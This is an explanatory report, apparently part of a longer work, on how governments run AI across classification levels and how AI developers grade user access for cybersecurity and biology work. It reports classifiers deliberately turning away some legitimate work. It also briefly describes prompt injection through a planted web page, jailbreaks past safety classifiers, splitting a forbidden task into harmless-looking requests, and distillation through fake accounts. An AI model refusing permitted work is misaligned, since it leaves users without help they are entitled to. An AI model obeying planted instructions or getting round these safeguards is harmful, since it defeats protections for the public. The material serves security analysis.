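This is another reason to give a model's output at least the model's own label, even if the text looks harmless. If A's engineers use the division's Secret assistant to write practice questions for a Confidential assistant, the questions get the label (Secret, {A}), and so does any model trained on them. The engineers can avoid this by generating the questions with a model trained only on Public and Confidential documents.

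## How do governments run AI across classification levels?

Governments give each classification level its own network and put a separate copy of the AI model on each network. They mostly avoid relying on software to stop secrets from moving to lower levels. FIDES and FLOWSH do rely on software for this, and they let an agent handle data from several levels on one computer.

The US Defense Department has an unclassified network, a Secret network called SIPR and a Top Secret network called JWICS. If Maria's organisation also had a separate network for each level, the Lindau closure plan would be on the Secret one. Maria works on the Confidential network, and the assistant there could not reach the plan, however she worded her questions.

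### Moving models and files between networks

A model trained only on public text can go on any of these networks. Staff can carry its weights up on a disk or send them through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Files coming down have to pass a program called a guard, which checks their labels and contents, and often a human reviewer. Reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they can read a two-page report, so a model trained on Secret files has to stay on the Secret network or move to a higher one. The logs stay there too, which makes it harder for the developer to find out why a model is giving bad answers.

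ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification across the US government, forbids agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any network not approved for that information. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

ISOO also describes an "asymmetric" system, which takes in outside information but doesn't pass on what its users enter. This resembles Bell and LaPadula's rules. A live web search would break this one-way flow, because search requests can reveal secrets. An agency can instead import copies of web pages at intervals and let the model search those.

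### What impact levels rate

The Defense Department rates cloud services by impact level, which indicates the most sensitive kind of data a service may hold. There is no level 1 or 3 because the Defense Information Systems Agency dropped them from an earlier set of six, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

| Impact level | Most sensitive data allowed |
|---|---|
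| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special controls |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 | Not officially settled; usually means above Secret |

Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official" term. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that Levels 6 and 7 both go no higher than Secret, which would leave little reason to have two separate levels.

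Level 6 keeps most of Level 5's security controls and adds a set for classified data, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. Coalfire, a security assessor, explains in *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* that Level 6 also requires dedicated infrastructure at every site. A company therefore can't serve the Secret network from spare computers in its ordinary data centres.

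An impact level limits what people may put into a system. It doesn't describe what a model has learned or which users may see a particular answer.

### Compartments inside a network

Separate networks divide data by classification level, but a Top Secret network also holds many compartments. Under a Department of Defense manual, the Director of National Intelligence's rules govern how compartmented intelligence is protected. The department also has Special Access Programs, which restrict particular projects to named people.

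Building a separate network for every combination of compartments would be impractical. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations at a single rank, and even if people used only thirty of them, agencies would need thirty networks. Agencies therefore have to separate most groups with software, even where they separate ranks with hardware. An assistant that searches files on JWICS still has to compare each reader's compartments with each document's label, as a company's assistant does with divisions A and B.

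### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, is for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5.

Martin reports 1.3 million users five months after the launch. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior research official, who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the second Trump administration. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title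 from another official. The officials must have counted differently or used figures from different dates, because a platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had.

Even at this level, approval takes time. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. By June, the company expected to start in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The launch came almost seven months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it followed months of security testing.

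GenAI.mil also does less than commercial products. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Harper reports that staff had created 100,000 agents there by April, so access to agents may vary between users. This gap is a security problem because it tempts people to paste sensitive work into a tool that ISOO's rule forbids.

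### Changing supplier on classified networks

According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), Anthropic's models were the first on the military's classified networks. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the administration designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August, but in September a second case was still before an appeals court and the Pentagon was still removing Claude.

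The War Department signed up replacements in May. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 (DefenseScoop, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising their contracts, so the agreements did not mean that all eight companies' models were already running on Secret computers.

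On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had reason to describe the switch favorably. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

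Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake. Having several makes it easier to drop a supplier but adds work, because each model must be installed separately on each network. Three models on three networks need nine installations, each with its own security approval and updates. Mazol said the department would go further and put frontier models on SIPR and JWICS and into Special Access Programs.

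### Training on classified data

The models in these agreements learned mostly from public text. The department also plans to train copies of AI models on classified data, in a data centre approved for classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, which cites *MIT Technology Review*. A model trained on secret accounts of past operations might give better advice on similar ones.

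Under the join rule, a model trained on Secret reports is Secret. If the reports came from five Special Access Programs, only people admitted to all five could use the model. The department could train a separate adapter for each program, but a small program might not have enough text to train one well.

US officials have published little about which classification level a model trained on classified information should have. In its notice, ISOO tells agencies to follow the existing classification rules and consult their security and IT staff, but it doesn't mention trained weights. Those rules require anyone who restates classified information in a new form to keep the source's markings. It would be reasonable to apply this requirement to weights that can reproduce a Secret report, but a supplier could argue that weights don't restate anything.

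The Pentagon has known for years that language models complicate classification. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models*, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said his team was writing such a guide and helping with another for the whole government. People kept asking him whether a model could combine unclassified facts into a classified one, and he thought it could. Several harmless details about a unit might together show where it will be and when, and maintenance manuals might reveal more together than separately. Lugo also doubted whether anyone could tell if such a secret was real. An official deciding whether to classify the model's answer would first have to find out whether the model had made it up.

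### Using AI to set the levels

In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of software that helps decide what is classified. The department has six months to start a small version, using a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. An original decision is the first ruling that a piece of information needs protection, and everyone who later repeats the information has to follow it.

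The case for automating these decisions is strong. Hundreds of officials can make them, and an Air Force notice describes old software, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Software that labeled 99% of those pages correctly would still mislabel 1.4 million. People might do worse, but neither Feinberg's order nor the Air Force notice, as Lawrence describes them, gives a human error rate for comparison.

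An error in a label affects every later check that relies on it.

| Later step | If the label is too low | If the label is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Shows the document to people without clearance | Hides it from people who need it |
| Training | Puts a secret into a model with many users | Wastes useful text or restricts the model |
| An agent's message | Lets the secret out | Blocks a harmless message |
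| Transfer to a lower network | The guard may let it through | The document stays where few can read it |

All these checks can work correctly and still produce the wrong result if the original classification decision was wrong. Such an error is worse than a mistake on one document because it spreads to everything that repeats the information. A single reference would make labels more consistent, but it would also apply any mistake it contained across the whole department.

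Josh Wallin, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he worried that software could also make mistakes faster and release harmless-looking pieces of information that an adversary could put together. Labels that are too high also cause military harm, because allies may not get information they need in time. The US rules require officials in significant doubt to choose the lower level, and ACME could follow that rule only if it can detect when its own classification is uncertain.

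ACME also needs a high classification label because it has to process material at the levels it assigns, and because a complete list of what the military considers secret would be very useful to a spy. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which AI models the trial would use.

### The Army system that let every user see everything

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is an Army system that connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. Anduril, a defence technology company, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September that year, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, called it "very high risk" in a memo.

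BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report, describes findings that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote. It also reports that outside companies' applications were running without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessing.

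The memo described what users could do and did not report a known leak. It shows that a login alone protects little, because the prototype treated all its data as having one label and every logged-in user as cleared for it. If the Army had connected an AI assistant that used its users' permissions, any user could have had it search all the data. Without logs, investigators could not have found out afterwards who had read what.

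Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli on an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight. The companies and the Army replied that the memo was out of date.

| Who | Reply |
|---|---|
| Anduril | The memo was an "outdated snapshot", and normal development had dealt with the problems |
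| Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder | The company had switched on features its software already had but the first prototype did not use |
| Palantir | Nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform |
| Leonel Garciga, Army chief information officer | Many problems took only days or weeks to fix, and he thought one application still had vulnerabilities |

*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports Luckey's reply, and *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), a later version of the Reuters story, reports Garciga's. Luckey's explanation is plausible, since developers often add access controls late in prototyping. But none of these statements describes a test in which a user with a low clearance tried and failed to open a restricted file.

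Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said staff should have raised the problems in conversation. Discussing a fault may get it fixed sooner, but it leaves no written record for a later inspector to check against.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 security teams were scanning new software continuously, and every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes NGC2 as "ready to scale" after exercises with two divisions. Code scans are a good response to the memo's complaint about flawed applications, but they don't show whether the permission rules are right, because an application with flawless code can still give every user access to every file.

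### Separate networks or one multilevel system?

Physical separation between ranks gives stronger protection than any method that relies on a model's behaviour. Jonas's earlier task was to compare the closure plan with a law firm's web page and then ask Maria for a staff list. On separate networks, this is safe but slow. He imports the page to the Secret network, where the assistant compares it with the plan. He then moves to the Confidential network to write to Maria. The assistant there has never received the plan, so it can't add the closing date to his message. Instructions planted in the web page may spoil the comparison, but they can't make the Secret assistant send the plan to an outsider.

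Separation also keeps secrets from leaking between classification levels through shared caches and memory. It doesn't stop a person from taking a secret to a lower level, or prevent leaks between compartments that share a network.

The main cost of separate networks is duplicated equipment. For example, three networks might each need 100 servers at their busiest hour, but at different times of day, so their combined demand never exceeds 180. A shared system would need 180 servers, while separate networks would need 300. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department already lacks the computing capacity for AI, and he wants smaller models where they are good enough. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company sells AI software to the military, told Fortune (2026) that secure AI infrastructure for the government was "probably a $2 billion market".

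Keeping separate copies of a model on each network also delays updates. If approval takes months on each network, an analyst with Top Secret access may be using an older and weaker model than a home subscriber. A multilevel system would need only one update, but evaluators would have to trust the software that keeps the levels apart, and most earlier attempts at such systems proved too expensive or inconvenient.

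For now, it is sensible to put each classification level on its own network and to separate groups within a network by checking permissions on every document. A failure in those checks would still be serious, especially between compartments, but it would expose the secret to people cleared for that level rather than to the public. The NGC2 prototype required a login but did not check permissions after that, so anyone approving an AI system for a classified network should test what a user with too few permissions can open.

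## How do AI developers grade outside users' access?

Government networks keep documents from people who aren't cleared to read them. AI developers who sell to the public also have to worry about what a model might do for a stranger. Suppose the security team in Maria's organisation wants to know whether an intruder could stop the machines at the Lindau factory. The most useful answer is a working attack, which a capable model might write using only public manuals. The attack would contain no secrets, but a criminal could use it too.

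Developers therefore grade the help a model gives. They apply the dominance test to tasks instead of documents, so a user may get help with a task if their level is high enough for it. An official had labelled the closure plan before Maria asked for it, but a user's request has no label, so software has to estimate from its wording whether the user means to repair a system or attack it.

### One model under two names

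Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable for anyone and Mythos for approved users only. On Fable, programs called classifiers check each request for dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable 5 launched in June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the system passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate work.

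Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable users were later allowed to look for flaws in software, starting in September. Requests for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) still went to an Opus model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but these diversions lowered Fable's score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 55.8%, compared with 60.9% for Mythos.

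### Who qualifies for cybersecurity work?

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which cover Mythos and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | What it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
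| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploits, attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work they do, and Red Team applicants have to prove it. An in-house team like the one in Maria's organisation must provide evidence of its testers' skills and of an established security programme, such as a current certificate. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications together with the US government.

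Some acts are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. The team could therefore use the model to find out how an intruder would stop the Lindau machines, but could not use it to physically damage one.

Approval normally covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Those clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model themselves. Without these limits, one approved firm could pass its access to hundreds of customers Anthropic had never checked.

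OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a product called Daybreak. OpenAI offers a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security assessments. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue but not Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

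| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Getting the same leniency from the newest general models requires a higher tier. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular people or projects and the user switches it on for the request. A team member doing routine work therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards, which resembles Cathy's choice to run a program below her full clearance.

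Anthropic and OpenAI initially differed more in how they granted access. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI was already adding tiers for verified users, the highest of which gave access to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both companies now let individuals apply for the lowest tier and reserve the higher ones for organisations.

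### Access for biologists

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A classifier may have trouble distinguishing between questions from someone developing a medicine and someone developing a weapon.

Anthropic initially kept professional biology work off Fable. In August, it offered scientists extra credits but said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biology and chemistry researchers would still have to use Opus models. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Approved scientists in the program can use Mythos with safeguards adjusted for professional research, though the safeguards for other fields still apply.

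OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for organisations. The applicant has to show who they are, where they work and that they may apply on the organisation's behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission, and the organisation may use the model only for the purposes in its approved application, such as vaccine development, diagnostics or supervised teaching. As under a need-to-know rule, a hospital approved for diagnostics can't automatically use the model for other work. OpenAI offers its most capable biology models separately, under the name GPT-Rosalind.

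The form also includes questions about misconduct reporting, periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. OpenAI thus relies on the institution to watch its own staff, much as a government relies on an agency's security officers.

### Separate models, classifiers and account rules

GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model, so OpenAI can check a user's account before the model receives a request. Unapproved users therefore can't get access by rewording a request. But they can still use GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have learned much of the same material, so OpenAI needs safeguards on its general models too.

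Fable and Mythos have the same weights, and only classifiers keep a Fable user from the restricted abilities. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards itself and commissioned tests from two outside organisations. None of the tests found a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a prompt or technique that gets past the safeguards with very serious results. That is good evidence against an easy, general bypass, but there may still be smaller ones. A user could also split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless.

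Classifiers also block honest users. Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers interrupt programmers over cybersecurity concerns about 60% less often per session, and that its biology classifiers react 85% less often to harmless medical and elementary questions. Without the original error rates, readers can't tell how many harmless requests the classifiers still block.

Other limits exist only as account rules. Nothing in the model prevents an approved tester from e-mailing an exploit to a friend, but the developer can forbid it in the contract, look for signs of it and close the tester's account.

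Roland and colleagues' removable modules would be stricter, because an unapproved user's version would lack most of the restricted skill. El Feghali and colleagues use a secret key to try to extend such grades to weights that anyone can download, where a developer can't cut off a user by closing an account.

### Ranks within a field, separate grants between fields

The cybersecurity tiers resemble clearances, rising from Defense Access to Red Team Access to Specialized Access. Biology access is granted separately, and even the highest cybersecurity tier leaves the biology safeguards on.

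A user's access at Anthropic can therefore be written as a pair (c, b), where c is one of four cybersecurity ranks, including "none", and b is whether the user has life-sciences approval, giving 4 × 2 = 8 combinations. A penetration tester with (Red Team, no) and a virologist with (none, yes) are incomparable, like members of divisions A and B, because neither has all of the other's access. A company that does both kinds of work needs the join of the two, (Red Team, yes), and must qualify for each part separately.

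Ranking users separately in each field differs from the labels in Maria's organisation, where one rank applied across both divisions. A Secret clearance reflects general trust in a person. Separate ranks make sense here because skill and honesty in testing bank software are poor evidence that someone should have help with viruses. OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is more like a compartment inside the top rank, since users in the Red tier still need it.

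### What happens after approval

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cybersecurity programme to the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank checks a customer's identity, learns what that customer's normal activity looks like and watches risky customers more closely. The comparison is good because the identity check is only the first step in both.

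By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days to check for misuse. It also requires that people be able to review what its automatic monitoring flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this, so most organisations can't use the cybersecurity programme there.

Companies with confidential data dislike having it retained, and some have exemptions. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which automatically monitors data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. They have a strong incentive to catch a rogue employee, but they are a weaker check if the customer itself is misusing the model.

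Developers can withdraw access quickly because the model runs on servers that they or their partners control. Anthropic can narrow or end a user's access through the programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets it warn users, slow their access or suspend them. Organisations in OpenAI's biology programme must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund. These measures do not recover an exploit or laboratory protocol that a user has already saved.

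If an organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier exceeds its limit of 75 users on the developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

### Levels for the biological data itself

A developer could avoid some of these decisions by not training a model on the most dangerous biological data. In the journal *Science* in February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed a way to do this. Their Biosecurity Data Levels would grade biological data in five tiers, from 0 to 4, much as biosafety levels grade laboratories.

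Most data would stay at level 0, open to everyone. The upper levels would cover a small set of results that link changes in a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes immunity. Controls would tighten with each level, from checking who is using the data to allowing analysis only inside secured computer systems.

The argument for the scheme is that a model trained without such results should be much worse at designing a dangerous virus. Some developers of biological models already leave out virus data, but they have had to guess which data matter. The results also come from slow, expensive laboratory work, so an attacker can't easily replace them. Withholding a dataset takes one decision, whereas a classifier has to judge every request correctly for as long as the model is in use.

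The scheme is limited because a great deal of virus data is already public, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who has them can fine-tune an open model on them, so the scheme would be most effective for results that laboratories haven't published yet. Vaccine researchers also need the data that the top tiers would restrict, and sometimes need it within days of an outbreak. Laboratories in poorer countries could lose access to findings based on samples they supplied.

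Labelling would be difficult too, because a measurement that looks harmless may become dangerous when someone combines it with another, as the Lindau cleaning contract did alongside the shift plan. Keeping the restricted set small and approving researchers quickly would reduce the harm to science, but a smaller set is more likely to leave out something dangerous.

Under the join rule, a model trained on level 4 data would also be level 4, and a developer could offer it only to scientists approved for level 4 data.

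### Who should decide who gets in?

Supporters of graded access argue that releasing a model without safeguards would arm attackers, while keeping it inside the company would leave defenders without it. Under graded access, a hospital's security staff can use the model to find a flaw before criminals do. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI describes its aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense".

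People can benefit from a model without being approved to use it themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the model into security products that companies already use and providing $35 million in credits for protecting open-source software. When an open-source project fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer.

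The word "kingmakers" in the Axios headline sums up the worry about private gatekeeping. A company that sells AI decides which security firms get Mythos, and a firm that has it may win customers from a rival that doesn't. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. Published criteria help applicants see what is missing, though an independent appeal would help more.

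Government involvement gives the decision some public authority, but it can also exclude foreign users. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it planned to offer the model first through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders, which it had just extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. US export controls then interrupted access. On 27 June, Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the government would let more than 100 companies and institutions have the model, though it was unclear which ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the group whose access returned as "US organizations", and Mythos 5.1 was also limited to American organisations at its launch in September. Such limits exclude European hospitals, which may run the same software as American ones and face the same criminals.

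Small users can get access more easily in some fields than in others. An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a photo ID. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still reach the Red Team tier if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A person who works alone can't reach that tier at either company, however talented they are. OpenAI's biology form asks for an institution with its own oversight, which excludes independent biologists. That restriction is easier to defend in biology, where one person's mistake could do more harm, but it still excludes honest people.

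Checking credentials doesn't show what someone intends to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development". They would have passed a check that admitted every working scientist. Their case supports monitoring users after approval, though nobody can count the cases that monitoring missed.

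Stolen accounts are a related danger. If each of 75 approved users had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 53%. Approved organisations are also attractive targets. Anthropic therefore requires Red Team organisations to use background checks, company-controlled devices and sign-in methods that a fake login page can't capture. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface only from network addresses on an approved list. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they do little to stop an approved employee from selling answers. Another limitation is that Anthropic asks organisations to attest to their own security controls.

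The hardest objection to answer is that access restrictions may soon be pointless. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can run it without an identity check. Rivals can also train their own models on a restricted model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and that the resulting models may lack adequate safeguards.

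Anthropic's own results suggest that an exceptional ability can soon become ordinary. Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench. Opus 5.5, from the company's less restricted line, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off and was in the verification programme by early October, weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. Both models belong to Anthropic, so the comparison doesn't measure how far behind open models are.

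Supporters can reply that even a few months' delay is valuable in cybersecurity, because attackers can't later exploit flaws that defenders have fixed in that time. There are fewer such fixes in biology, where developing a vaccine can take years and immunizing people takes more time. A short delay is therefore a much better argument for Mythos's cybersecurity limits than for its biology limits, which would have to last far longer to give the same protection.
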